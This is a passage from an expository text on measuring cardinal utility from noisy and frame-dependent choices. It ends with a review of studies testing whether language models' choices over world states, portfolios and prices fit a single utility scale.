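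This happens because the utility differences shrink while the errors stay the same size. When ω is 5, utility is −1/(4x⁴), and going from $1 to any larger sum adds less than a quarter of a unit. Errors with σ = 1 are large compared with such differences, so the choice is close to a coin toss. The unit of utility is arbitrary for one agent with a known utility function, but not once we compare different values of ω and assume errors of the same size for all of them.

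Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem arises with either of the two utility formulas economists use most, for every pair of gambles that cautious and bold people rank differently, and for any independent errors with the same distribution. Raising the prizes makes the problem worse.

Their remedy is a random parameter model, which puts the error in ω. The agent's risk aversion fluctuates, and she takes the gamble whenever it is below 0.19. A higher usual level of ω then always makes her less likely to take the gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated both models using data from an earlier experiment with 253 subjects. The average elasticity was 0.66 with errors in utility and 0.75 with errors in ω. For the most risk-averse subjects, the corresponding figures were 1.46 and 1.87.

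The random parameter model also fits the fact that people don't pick £100 over £200, since no value of ω would make them do so. But it doesn't allow for slips, so a single choice of an obviously worse gamble would contradict it. It also gives up the idea this section began with, because how often the agent takes the gamble now depends on how far her usual ω is from 0.19, not on the size of the utility gap. The cardinal scale comes from expected utility theory, as it did for von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the model only has to describe the randomness correctly.

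### Fast and slow choices

Without assumptions about the errors, we may not even be able to tell from choice frequencies which option is better. Suppose B has 0.5 more utility than A, and the error adds 1 to A's apparent utility 60% of the time and subtracts 1.5 from it the other 40%. The errors average zero, but the agent picks A 60% of the time.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proposes also using response times, based on the common finding that people choose faster when the options seem further apart. In the example, A is ahead by only 0.5 when the agent picks it, while B is ahead by 2 when she picks B, so she should pick A slowly and B quickly.

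Their condition is that, by every deadline, the agent has picked A at least as often as B. If it holds, A is at least as good as B. The agent chooses before a deadline only when the gap, including the error, exceeds a certain size. So when the condition holds, gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as B. The average gap therefore favours A or is zero, and since the errors average zero, this average is the true utility gap. In the example, B leads at the early deadlines, so the misleading 60% does not count as evidence for A.

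Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that standard random utility models always produce data that meet this condition. So do drift-diffusion models, in which evidence for each option accumulates until it reaches a threshold. If the errors are symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that the agent has never compared. Suppose she usually picks both A and B over C, but picks A faster. The gap between A and C is then probably larger than the gap between B and C, so she should prefer A to B.

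Response times therefore give more information about the size of gaps, but they do not remove the doubt about easy choices. The boy will presumably choose the bicycle with the bell every time, and quickly. A long description of a gamble can also slow a choice that is not close.

### Fitting a whole utility curve

In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) combine expected utility with the logit formula to estimate a complete utility curve without assuming a formula for it. They assume the agent adds an independent random error to the expected utility of each gamble, and that σ is the same for all gambles. They also assume her utility rises with money, has a limited slope and is concave, meaning that marginal utility never rises.

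The interviewer records a series of choices between pairs of gambles. The method then estimates σ and the utility of each prize by looking for the values that make the recorded choices most probable under the logit formula. Dividing all utilities by σ makes this a convex problem, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a false peak. The method then joins the utilities of neighbouring prizes with straight lines. The choices determine only the ratio of utility to σ, so Chen and Liu separate the two by setting the utility of the lowest possible outcome to 0 and that of the highest to 1.

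They prove that the estimate approaches the true curve as the interviewer asks more questions, if the number of questions grows faster than the number of different prizes. With N well-spread prizes and K sufficiently varied questions, the error shrinks roughly as 1/N + √(N/K). More prizes give a finer curve, but each one adds another unknown to estimate.

Chen and Liu tested the method only on a simulated agent, whose utility for sums up to $100,000 followed a known curve. Estimating σ worked much better than fixing it at a wrong value, and assuming concavity reduced the number of questions needed. Anyone who wants to find out whether marginal utility falls can't assume concavity, but the method still worked without it, though more slowly.

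The simulated agent chose almost at random. Its σ was 10, while its utilities ran from 0 to 1, so it would pick even the highest prize over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Asked the same question twice, it would repeat its answer barely more than half the time. Chen and Liu cite an estimate that people choosing between gambles do so 75–85% of the time. They measured the method's errors on the scale of utility divided by σ, on which the true curve rises from 0 to 0.1. After 1,000 varied questions with 200 prizes, the largest error at any prize still averaged 0.15, more than the height of the whole curve. Some of this error may be in the curve's unit rather than its shape. A more consistent agent would have a much taller curve on this scale, so the method would probably do better with real people, but this test doesn't show how many questions they would have to answer.

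People who violate expected utility pose a different problem, because the method treats their violations as noise. Someone might always choose A over B and D over C in Allais's example. Under expected utility, the utility gap between A and B must equal the gap between C and D, so any utility function that makes one of her choices more likely makes the other less likely. The best-fitting model therefore gives each choice a probability of 50%, as if she chose at random, even though she makes the same choices every time.

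Developers of language models use the same logit assumption on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs so that the logit formula predicts people's choices from the differences between scores. They train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The comparisons usually come from many people. If 73% of them prefer a joke to a plain answer, the joke will score about one point higher, whether they care a lot about the difference or hardly at all.

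## Can an agent whose choices depend on wording satisfy the axioms?

Repeating a question helps an interviewer deal with random errors, but it will not show that a person's answers depend on the wording. If he always words his questions the same way, her answers may be perfectly consistent, and he will never learn that different wording would have produced a different utility curve.

A frame is a feature of a choice's presentation that doesn't change the outcomes, such as the wording, the order of the options or a label. Description invariance requires the agent to make the same choice in every frame.

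### An assumption hidden in the notation

None of the lists of axioms in the previous sections included description invariance, but all the methods rely on it. The axioms are about outcomes, but the interviewer has to ask about them in words. Transitivity, for example, links a choice between x and y to a choice between y and z. If the interviewer describes y differently in the two questions, the axiom applies only if both descriptions count as the same option. A standard sequence has the same weakness, because £400 is the end of one step and the start of the next.

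Some people in the holiday questionnaire responded inconsistently to two descriptions of the same Paris weekend. They may have ranked holidays transitively but violated description invariance.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this principle invariance and describe it as "so basic that it is tacitly assumed" when theorists define the options. They consider two ways an agent could satisfy it. She could translate every description into one standard form before choosing. People do something similar when they see a white circle as round and white even from a sharp angle in dim light, but they do not do this automatically with choices. She could instead value every gamble at its average winnings, so it would not matter whether the interviewer spoke of gains or losses, but then her marginal utility of money would be constant. An agent whose marginal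 utility falls needs some other protection against wording, such as translating descriptions into a standard form.

### Six hundred lives

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read how many people each programme would save, and another group of 155 read how many would die.

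| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual student switching programmes. But if the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen the certain programme under the first wording and the risky one under the second.

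Suppose we infer a utility scale for the number of survivors, with u(0) = 0 and u(600) = 1. Under expected utility, the majority choice in the first group implies that u(200) is above 1/3, so marginal utility falls as the number of survivors rises. The majority choice in the second group implies that u(200) is below 1/3, so marginal utility rises. Probability weighting can reconcile these choices only if the weight on a one-third chance changes with the wording.

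The two versions may not be equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400. This objection is weaker against a study of lung cancer treatments by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, which Tversky and Kahneman also discuss. Respondents read either that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and recovery or that 10 of 100 die, with matching figures for radiation therapy and for later years. Radiation kills nobody during treatment but has a lower survival rate after five years. In the survival version, 18% of respondents chose it, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

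Framing can also lead people to choose an option that is worse in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who chose both the sure gain and the risky loss ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When the experimenters showed the two combinations to 86 other people, all picked the better one. The separate choices produced a similar pattern when the payoffs were real.

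### When context changes the outcome

An agent's preference can change between two situations because the outcomes differ, which is not a framing effect. The family in Frisch's question may prefer a ham to cinema tickets only until it has a ham. Frisch included the family's existing budget (the delivery situation) in the question, so the two answers concern different outcomes and do not conflict.

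In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) define a frame as information that affects choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a picture of a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue. They contrast these with a matchmaker choosing which man from a group to introduce to a particular woman. The choice depends on who the woman is, but her identity is not a frame, because introducing the same man to another woman would be a different outcome.

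Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest testing whether a feature belongs to the option or to the act of choosing by imagining that someone else chooses on the agent's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But if the agent asks for more because she has just seen a large, irrelevant number, the number's effect belongs to her act of choosing, since it disappears when another person chooses for her.

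Analysts may disagree about how to apply the test in some cases. Suppose a person prefers x to y the day before receiving one of them, and y to x on the day itself. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choosing as a condition of choice, so the two answers conflict. They accept that other analysts may treat it as part of what is chosen, in which case the answers are consistent.

### One utility scale per frame

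An agent can be sensitive to wording and still satisfy all the axioms within each frame. Suppose an interviewer asks an agent all his questions about gambles in frame f, and her answers satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. By the theorem, she then has a utility function u_f, unique up to unit and zero. If he repeats the questions in frame g, he may get a different function, u_g. Her answers in each frame will still pass every check he makes within that frame.

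A single cardinal utility u serves all the frames only if, for every frame f,

u_f = a_f · u + b_f, with a_f greater than zero.

If u represents her choices between gambles in frame f, then u and u_f represent the same ranking, so by the uniqueness part of the theorem each is a positive affine transformation of the other. Conversely, if all the u_f are related in this way, she ranks every pair of gambles the same in every frame. To test this, the interviewer can give two outcomes the same utilities in every frame, say u_f(£0) = 0 and u_f(£100) = 1, and then check whether every other sum also has the same utility in every frame.

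Changing the frame can alter some features of an agent's utility function and leave others the same. Bernheim and Rangel discuss "coherent arbitrariness", a pattern that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec studied, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's choices, but those choices are consistent with one another for any given number. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, the agent's utility for amounts y and z of two goods is u(y) + d·v(z), where d depends on the number she has seen. Changing d changes how much of one good she would give up for the other, so no single utility function for bundles fits her choices in every frame. But d only rescales v and leaves u unchanged, so the marginal utility of each good, taken separately, falls at the same rate in every frame.

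### Making the wording part of the option

One way to restore consistency is to treat "200 people saved" and "400 people die" as different options. Someone who chooses the certain programme in one wording and the risky one in the other then violates no axiom.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) develops this idea formally. The agent ranks instructions expressed in words, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". If her rankings satisfy the axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility over states and outcomes as she conceives them. In the cancer example, the axioms don't require her to recognise that "90 live" means "10 die". If she does recognise this, the analyst adds it to the list of statements the agent takes for granted. Description invariance thus becomes an assumption about which descriptions a particular agent recognises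 as equivalent.

This strategy risks excusing any pattern of choices. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines in detail John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If we count "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down mountaineering" as two options, the cycle disappears, because he can rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

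If we may always divide the options more finely, we can remove any cycle this way, and transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. Broome proposes two remedies. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, or we could allow any division but require indifference where no such difference exists. Either way, we need a view about which preferences are rational. This is a problem for the position Broome describes in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which holds that no single preference can be irrational, only certain combinations.

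James Dreier tried to avoid such a judgement by asking whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. His test is whether Maurice would prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering, if he could imagine that choice. Mamou objects that someone else might have the same cycle for an equally good reason and fail the test. That person might feel homesick in Rome because she knows she could have stayed at home, and still prefer mountaineering to any version of staying at home. In Mamou's view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of the problem captures what matters to the agent, so it cannot determine which descriptions are legitimate.

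Defining options very finely creates a practical problem for measuring utility as well as a philosophical one. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a question counted as part of the option, each option would occur in only one question, so one answer could not be used to predict another. The interviewer also could not build a standard sequence, because £400 as the end of one step would be a different option from £400 as the start of the next.

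Dreier's question still helps decide what to include. Maurice might pay something to avoid looking like a coward, but few people would pay to have a doctor describe the same 400 deaths as 200 survivals. Tversky and Kahneman's version of invariance applies to descriptions that the agent would regard as equivalent on reflection.

### Keeping what every frame agrees on

A second approach keeps the options as they are and trusts only the choices that survive every change of frame. Salant and Rubinstein say that x beats y if the agent chooses x over y in all frames. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is slightly different: x beats y if she never chooses y when x is available. If she has a utility scale in each frame, and any set of options can appear in any frame, their rule reduces to

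u_f(x) > u_f(y) for every frame f.

This frame-robust preference is transitive, since if x beats y and y beats z in every frame, x also beats z in every frame. It is usually incomplete, because it does not rank options whose order changes with the frame. (When there are no such utility scales, Bernheim and Rangel's relation may fail to be transitive, but they prove that it never runs in a circle.)

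Suppose an interviewer has measured someone's utility for money in two frames, setting u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1 in both.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of £50 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Utility added by the second £50 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Value of the first £50 relative to the second | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Chance of £100, otherwise £0, that is as good as a sure £50 | 60% | 75% |

If he offers her a choice between a sure £50 and a 55% chance of £100, she takes the £50 in both frames. If the chance is 80%, she gambles in both. If it is 70%, she gambles in the first frame and takes the £50 in the second, so she has no frame-robust preference between the two options. Her robust preferences are therefore compatible with any value of u(£50) from 0.6 to 0.75.

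Marginal utility falls in both frames, so the interviewer can be confident that it falls, but he can say only that the first £50 is worth between one and a half and three times as much as the second. If both curves have the form u = xʳ, doubling a sum lowers marginal utility by 17% in one frame and 33% in the other. If two people share her scale, with the same unit, moving £50 from one who has £100 to one who has nothing raises total utility by 0.2 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. Her answers are therefore enough to support Pigou's conclusion that such a transfer raises total utility, but not to determine by how much.

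We learn much less from the approach in the disease problem. If someone chooses as the majority does under both wordings, u(200) is above 1/3 under one wording and below it under the other, so we cannot even say whether the marginal utility of lives saved rises or falls.

Blume and colleagues also obtain a set of utility functions when an agent's preferences are incomplete, and they suggest reading the set as a lack of confidence in her own tastes. That reading does not fit every agent whose choices depend on wording, because she may answer each question with complete confidence and never notice that her answers differ.

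The range also depends on which frames the interviewer tries, and an extra frame can widen it but never narrow it. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices beforehand, such as those in which the presentation confused the agent, but they want the reasons stated openly. Salant and Rubinstein warn that the robust ranking can be hard to interpret. They imagine someone who considers only the first few options that catch her attention, with the number varying between occasions. She chooses x over y in every frame only if she both prefers x and notices it first. Swapping her preference order with the order in which she notices options would leave the robust ranking unchanged, so an analyst cannot tell from it which order expresses her preferences.

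### Pooling the frames

To get a complete ranking, the interviewer might combine the answers from all the frames and let the majority decide each pair. But this can produce a cycle even when the answers within each frame are transitive. Suppose an agent ranks three options as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | A | B | C |
| Frame 2 | B | C | A |
| Frame 3 | C | A | B |

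She prefers A to B in frames 1 and 3, B to C in frames 1 and 2, and C to A in frames 2 and 3. By majority across the three frames, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is Condorcet's paradox, with frames in place of voters.

An interviewer who picked frames at random and did not record them might mistake her for someone who makes random errors. She picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C two-thirds of the time. Under the logit formula, she would then pick A over C 80% of the time, but she does so only 33% of the time. No other error distribution can fit her choices if the model assumes she picks the better option of each pair more than half the time, because no utility scale can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

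He could average the utilities instead of counting majorities. That always gives a transitive ranking, but he then faces the problem Robbins found in comparing people, because each frame's scale has its own arbitrary unit. In the money example, averaging the two scales with u(£100) set to 1 puts £50 at 0.675, so the first £50 is worth 2.08 times the second. If he sets u(£50) to 1 in both frames and then averages, the ratio is exactly 2. The difference is small here, but her answers don't determine which average he should use or whether the two frames deserve equal weight.

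In *Choice and individual welfare*, Chambers and Hayashi (2008) study rules that turn any collection of choice frequencies into a complete and transitive ranking. Their main axiom is that if two sets of data each support x over y, the combined data must too. Together with some further conditions, this axiom implies that options are ranked by a weighted sum of how often the agent chooses them in each situation. In the example above, A, B and C tie if the weights are equal, and A ranks first if the first frame has more weight. The weights express what Chambers and Hayashi call a "prior view" of how much each choice matters, so the analyst has to supply them.

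### Measuring the effect of a label

An interviewer who records the frame may be able to estimate its effect and remove it. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) considers frames that attach to single options, such as a "best-seller" badge in an online shop. A product x has utility u(x) without the badge and u(x) + v(x) with it, where v(x) is never negative.

This model rules out some patterns of choice. If a shopper passes over a product that has a badge, removing the badge should not change what she buys. The model also limits how a whole population can choose. Suppose 70% of shoppers choose product a when nothing has a badge, and 45% do when only b or only c has one. Each badge alone draws away 25% of shoppers, so both together can draw away at most 50%, and the model is wrong if fewer than 20% still choose a.

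Cheung and Masatlioglu also give a version in which choice probabilities follow the logit formula. The data then determine the utility gaps between products and the effect of each badge in the same unit. For example, if shoppers pick a over b at odds of two to one when neither has a badge, but pick each equally often when only b has one, the badge is worth 0.69 to b, the same as the utility gap between a and b. The differences in u can stay the same whichever products carry badges, even though the shoppers' choices change.

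The method requires a version of the choice without the frame, or at least agreement on which version to treat as the base. When the frame is a badge in a shop, the shop can take it down. The disease problem has no unframed version, because anyone who asks about the 600 people has to describe what will happen to them, and neither counting survivors nor counting deaths is the obvious base.

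## Do language models' choices fit a single cardinal utility?

A language model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and if each question comes in a new conversation, it cannot copy its earlier answers. With some models, an interviewer can also read the exact probability of each answer. All the choices are hypothetical, because the model receives nothing whichever option it picks.

Several groups of researchers have tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. The choices mostly fit a single ranking, but they fit a single cardinal scale much less well, because the gaps in utility between options depend on how the researchers ask the questions.

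### Five hundred states of the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models to say which of two states they would prefer, answering only A or B. They asked each question with the states in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted Thurstone's model with independent errors, which gives each state its own average utility μ and standard deviation.

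Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more definite preferences. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, with a rate below 1% for the largest models. Their fitted utilities predicted more of the choices left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average.

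This kind of accuracy tests only the order of the utilities. A prediction counts as correct if the model picks the option the formula rates as more likely, which is always the one with the higher μ. Replacing every μ with its cube would change the gaps between utilities but leave every prediction the same. So even 100% accuracy would give no evidence about whether marginal utility falls.

Pooling the two orders can also hide position bias. A model that always answers A, whatever A describes, picks each option half the time, and this is fitted as indifference.

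Mazeika and colleagues ran one test of the gaps between utilities. They added lotteries to the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and used the model's choices to fit a utility to each lottery. They compared this with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Cubing the utilities would usually spoil the match, so close agreement would suggest that the scale from choice frequencies is also a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. The average error was smaller in more capable models. This was also true of lotteries with unstated probabilities, such as the outcome of an election, where the correlation between error and MMLU score was −0.68. But the error can still be substantial even if it falls as models become more capable. And because a sensible agent values a lottery somewhere between its prizes, a model can get a fairly low error by valuing every lottery about midway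 between them.

Some of the paper's most striking results depend only on the order of the utilities. For a quantity N of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the researchers fitted the curve U = a·ln N + b, then found the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. By this calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Any increasing transformation of the scale preserves that equality, so the exchange rate would hold even if the gaps between utilities were meaningless. The curve's shape does depend on the scale, because the claim that each further life adds less utility than the last is about gaps.

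### Reading utility gaps off the model

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that an interviewer need not always infer utility gaps from choice frequencies. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these logits u into probabilities:

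P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ).

Here τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If the model has to answer with a single token, A or B, this is the logit formula from random utility theory, with τ in place of σ. With a logit gap of 1, the model picks the option with the higher logit 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% at 0.5.

To prove the equivalence, add τεᵢ to each logit, where the errors εᵢ are independent and the chance of an error below z is exp(−e^−z). The model picks the token with the highest total. Write t for e^(−εᵢ), which has the density e^−t. Given t, the chance that token j falls short of token i is exp(−t·e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). Multiplying these chances over all the other tokens and averaging over t gives

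∫₀^∞ exp(−t·Σⱼ e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)) dt = 1 / Σⱼ e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ),

which is the softmax probability.

Anyone can inspect the logits of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. The interviewer can then measure the gap between two options from a single question, even if the model would give the same answer every time, whereas a person who always gives the same answer reveals only how they rank the options.

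But the proof applies to any numbers that go through softmax. When a model completes the sentence "The capital of France is", Paris gets a higher logit than Lyon, and the difference would count as a utility gap under the same formula. The probabilities from any single prompt will fit the formula. The logits describe preferences only if the gap between two options stays the same from one prompt to another, which has to be tested empirically.

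### Six tests with portfolios

Buchanan and Foster therefore tested twelve models, seven open-weight and five proprietary. Each prompt described two or three investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model had to answer with one letter. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering. For the proprietary models, whose full logits are hidden, the researchers estimated most of the probabilities by repeating each question 20 to 50 times.

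| Test | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk gets more probability | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
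| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, leaves the odds between those two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

(Despite its name, the last condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles.)

Many models favour whichever option comes first or has a certain label. To correct for this, the researchers also asked each question with the portfolios swapped. Suppose the logit of A is 3 higher than that of B in the original question and 1 lower after the swap. They attribute half the difference between 3 and −1, which is 2, to the portfolios, and the remaining 1 to position.

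The reflexivity scores have no such correction, because they measure the effect of position. Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all the probability on one of two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also matters when the options differ. In the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had nearly equal estimated utility. That would be a serious problem for an interviewer building a standard sequence, which relies on judgements of indifference.

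Adding an irrelevant third portfolio rarely needs to change which of the other two a model prefers, but it can greatly change the odds of choosing one over the other. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, which is what we would see if the third portfolio always changed those odds by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

This comparison favors Llama because all its logit gaps are small. An extra percentage point of return adds about 1.5 to Gemma's logit but only 0.04 to Llama's. In terms of return, the third portfolio shifts Gemma's comparison by roughly 2 percentage points and Llama's by roughly 4, so Gemma is steadier by this measure despite having the worst score.

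### How fast does marginal utility fall?

The researchers then fitted a utility function to the choices. For a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in per cent, it is

V = m − β(m² + s²).

This is the expected value of r − βr² for an uncertain return r, so the marginal utility of return is 1 − 2βr. The estimate of β was positive in all twelve models. An extra percentage point is worth less at a return of 10% than at zero, by 6% in Qwen 3 8B and 23% in Ministral 3 8B.

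The formula can only be a rough approximation, because on Ministral's curve an investor would become worse off as returns rose above 44%. The models also received only two numbers for each portfolio, so they may have been trading one number off against the other without weighing possible outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster had selected the pairs of portfolios to make the estimates precise. When they drew pairs at random instead, β changed by no more than 12% in any of the seven open-weight models. But the slope, in logits per unit of V, rose in all seven, by 7% to 47%, and the formula explained 48–71% of the variation in logit gaps, down from 89–98%. Some loss of fit is natural because the random pairs differed less. The change in slope is harder to reconcile with a single cardinal scale, which would have the same slope whichever pairs the interviewer picked.

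The wording had a larger effect. The table gives the percentage fall in marginal utility between returns of zero and 10%, calculated from the β estimates for the four models that the researchers also asked to reason in writing before answering.

| Model | Standard wording | Compact list | Neutral wording | Standard task with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 0.3% | 12% | 10% |
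| Ministral 3 8B | 23% | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% | 13% | 10% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6% | 7% | 7% | 8% |

Llama's marginal utility falls noticeably under the standard wording but hardly at all when the same figures appear as a compact list. These models have a different utility curve for each wording. An interviewer could conclude that marginal utility does not rise, but could not tell how fast it falls for Llama and Ministral. Larger models may be more consistent. Gemma 4 31B gave 9%, 9% and 10% under the three wordings, though Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 6% to 10%.

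Written reasoning made the position bias larger in all four models and reversed its direction in Qwen.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, report more favourable results for reasoning. Models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom more often with their reasoning mode switched on. The researchers then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When offered a sure sum or a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly when the average winnings exceeded the sure sum. Its utility fitted the curve u = xʳ with r close to 1, so its marginal utility of money was nearly constant.

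Tversky and Kahneman thought an agent could avoid framing effects in two ways, one of which is to value gambles at their average winnings. This model did so, but its choices still changed when the researchers induced fear. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled. Inducing fear by altering its internal activations had a milder effect. Both methods lowered r below 1, as if each extra pound had begun to matter less. The model may just have been following instructions when the prompt told it to be afraid, but the altered activations contained no instruction.

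### Prices for flights, flats and hotels

Some software uses a language model to estimate what a user would pay for things, then builds a utility function from the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers. The function is meant to represent the preferences of the user, which the model reads in a short description, rather than the model's own.

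The models answered two kinds of question. An item question asks for the most the user would pay for, say, a particular flight. A comparison question gives two flights with their prices, and asks how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent. (A negative answer means that the second flight would have to be cheaper.)

Ford and colleagues assume that an item x at price p has the utility U(x) − p. Every dollar then has the same utility, so dollars can measure the value of flights as eggs measured the value of bread. They put no restriction on the value of each item, but the assumption still has two consequences that they can check:

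- Item answers must agree with comparisons. If the user would pay $300 for flight x and $450 for flight y, and the prices are $220 and $360, the two offers are worth $80 and $90 to her. The comparison question should therefore give $10.
- Comparisons must add up. If the answer is $30 for a third flight compared with x, and −$20 for y compared with the third flight, it must be $10 for y compared with x.

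Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times. The questions covered three kinds of product, with three user descriptions for each. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers found the item values that best reproduced the average answers, then tested whether the remaining error was too large to be due to chance. All six models failed the joint test. Five also failed for every individual combination, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed for four. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of price, and how often answers to the two kinds of question disagreed.

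| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Item answers conflict with comparison | The two imply opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
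| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The two kinds of question usually gave different utility gaps between options, but rarely a different ranking. Comparisons also failed to add up in 6% to 69% of the checks, though these failures almost never involved a reversal of preference. Qwen had the fewest statistically clear conflicts and the largest error for hotels, presumably because its answers varied more between calls.

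For flights, the researchers had 19 adjustable item values to fit 38 average answers. For hotels, they had only three values to fit 23 answers, so the fit could accommodate much less inconsistency. Hotels are therefore not necessarily a harder subject for the models.

A perfectly consistent user could also fail these tests if her marginal utility of money falls as she has more of it. Suppose she has $1,000, her utility is the value of the room plus the square root of the money she has left, and she would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $600 for another. Subtracting her item answers gives a difference of $400. But if both rooms started at $100, the better room's price would have to rise by $428 to make her indifferent, because each dollar matters less to her when she has spent less. This explanation works best when prices are a large part of the user's budget, yet the apartments, at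 about $2,400 a month, fitted much better than the hotels, at about $550.

People's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is worded. Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

### One ranking or several?

The fits described so far assume that a model has one utility for each option and that any inconsistency is noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven open-weight models and four tasks. The models compared 50 items in each task, choosing the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers used four wordings of the question, both orders of the options, and random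 labels.

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. It should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap in utility between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers measured how far the model's choices fell short of it on average, and compared this with the shortfall that sampling noise would produce if choice probabilities depended only on the difference between two items' overall win rates.

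In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was too large to be noise. This was still true when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, although the excess over noise was less than four percentage points in about two-thirds of the combinations. The largest excess was about nine points, for one model's moral choices.

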